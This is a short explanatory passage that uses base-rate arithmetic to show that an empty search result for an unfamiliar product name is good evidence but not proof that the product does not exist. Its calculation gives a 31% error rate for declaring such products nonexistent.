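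An empty search result is good evidence, but not proof, that something does not exist. Suppose 90% of the unfamiliar product names that users ask about are real, and a search finds 95% of the real ones and none of the invented ones. Of every 1,000 names, the search finds nothing for 45 real products and 100 invented ones. If the model tells users that these 145 products do not exist, it will be wrong 31% of the time.
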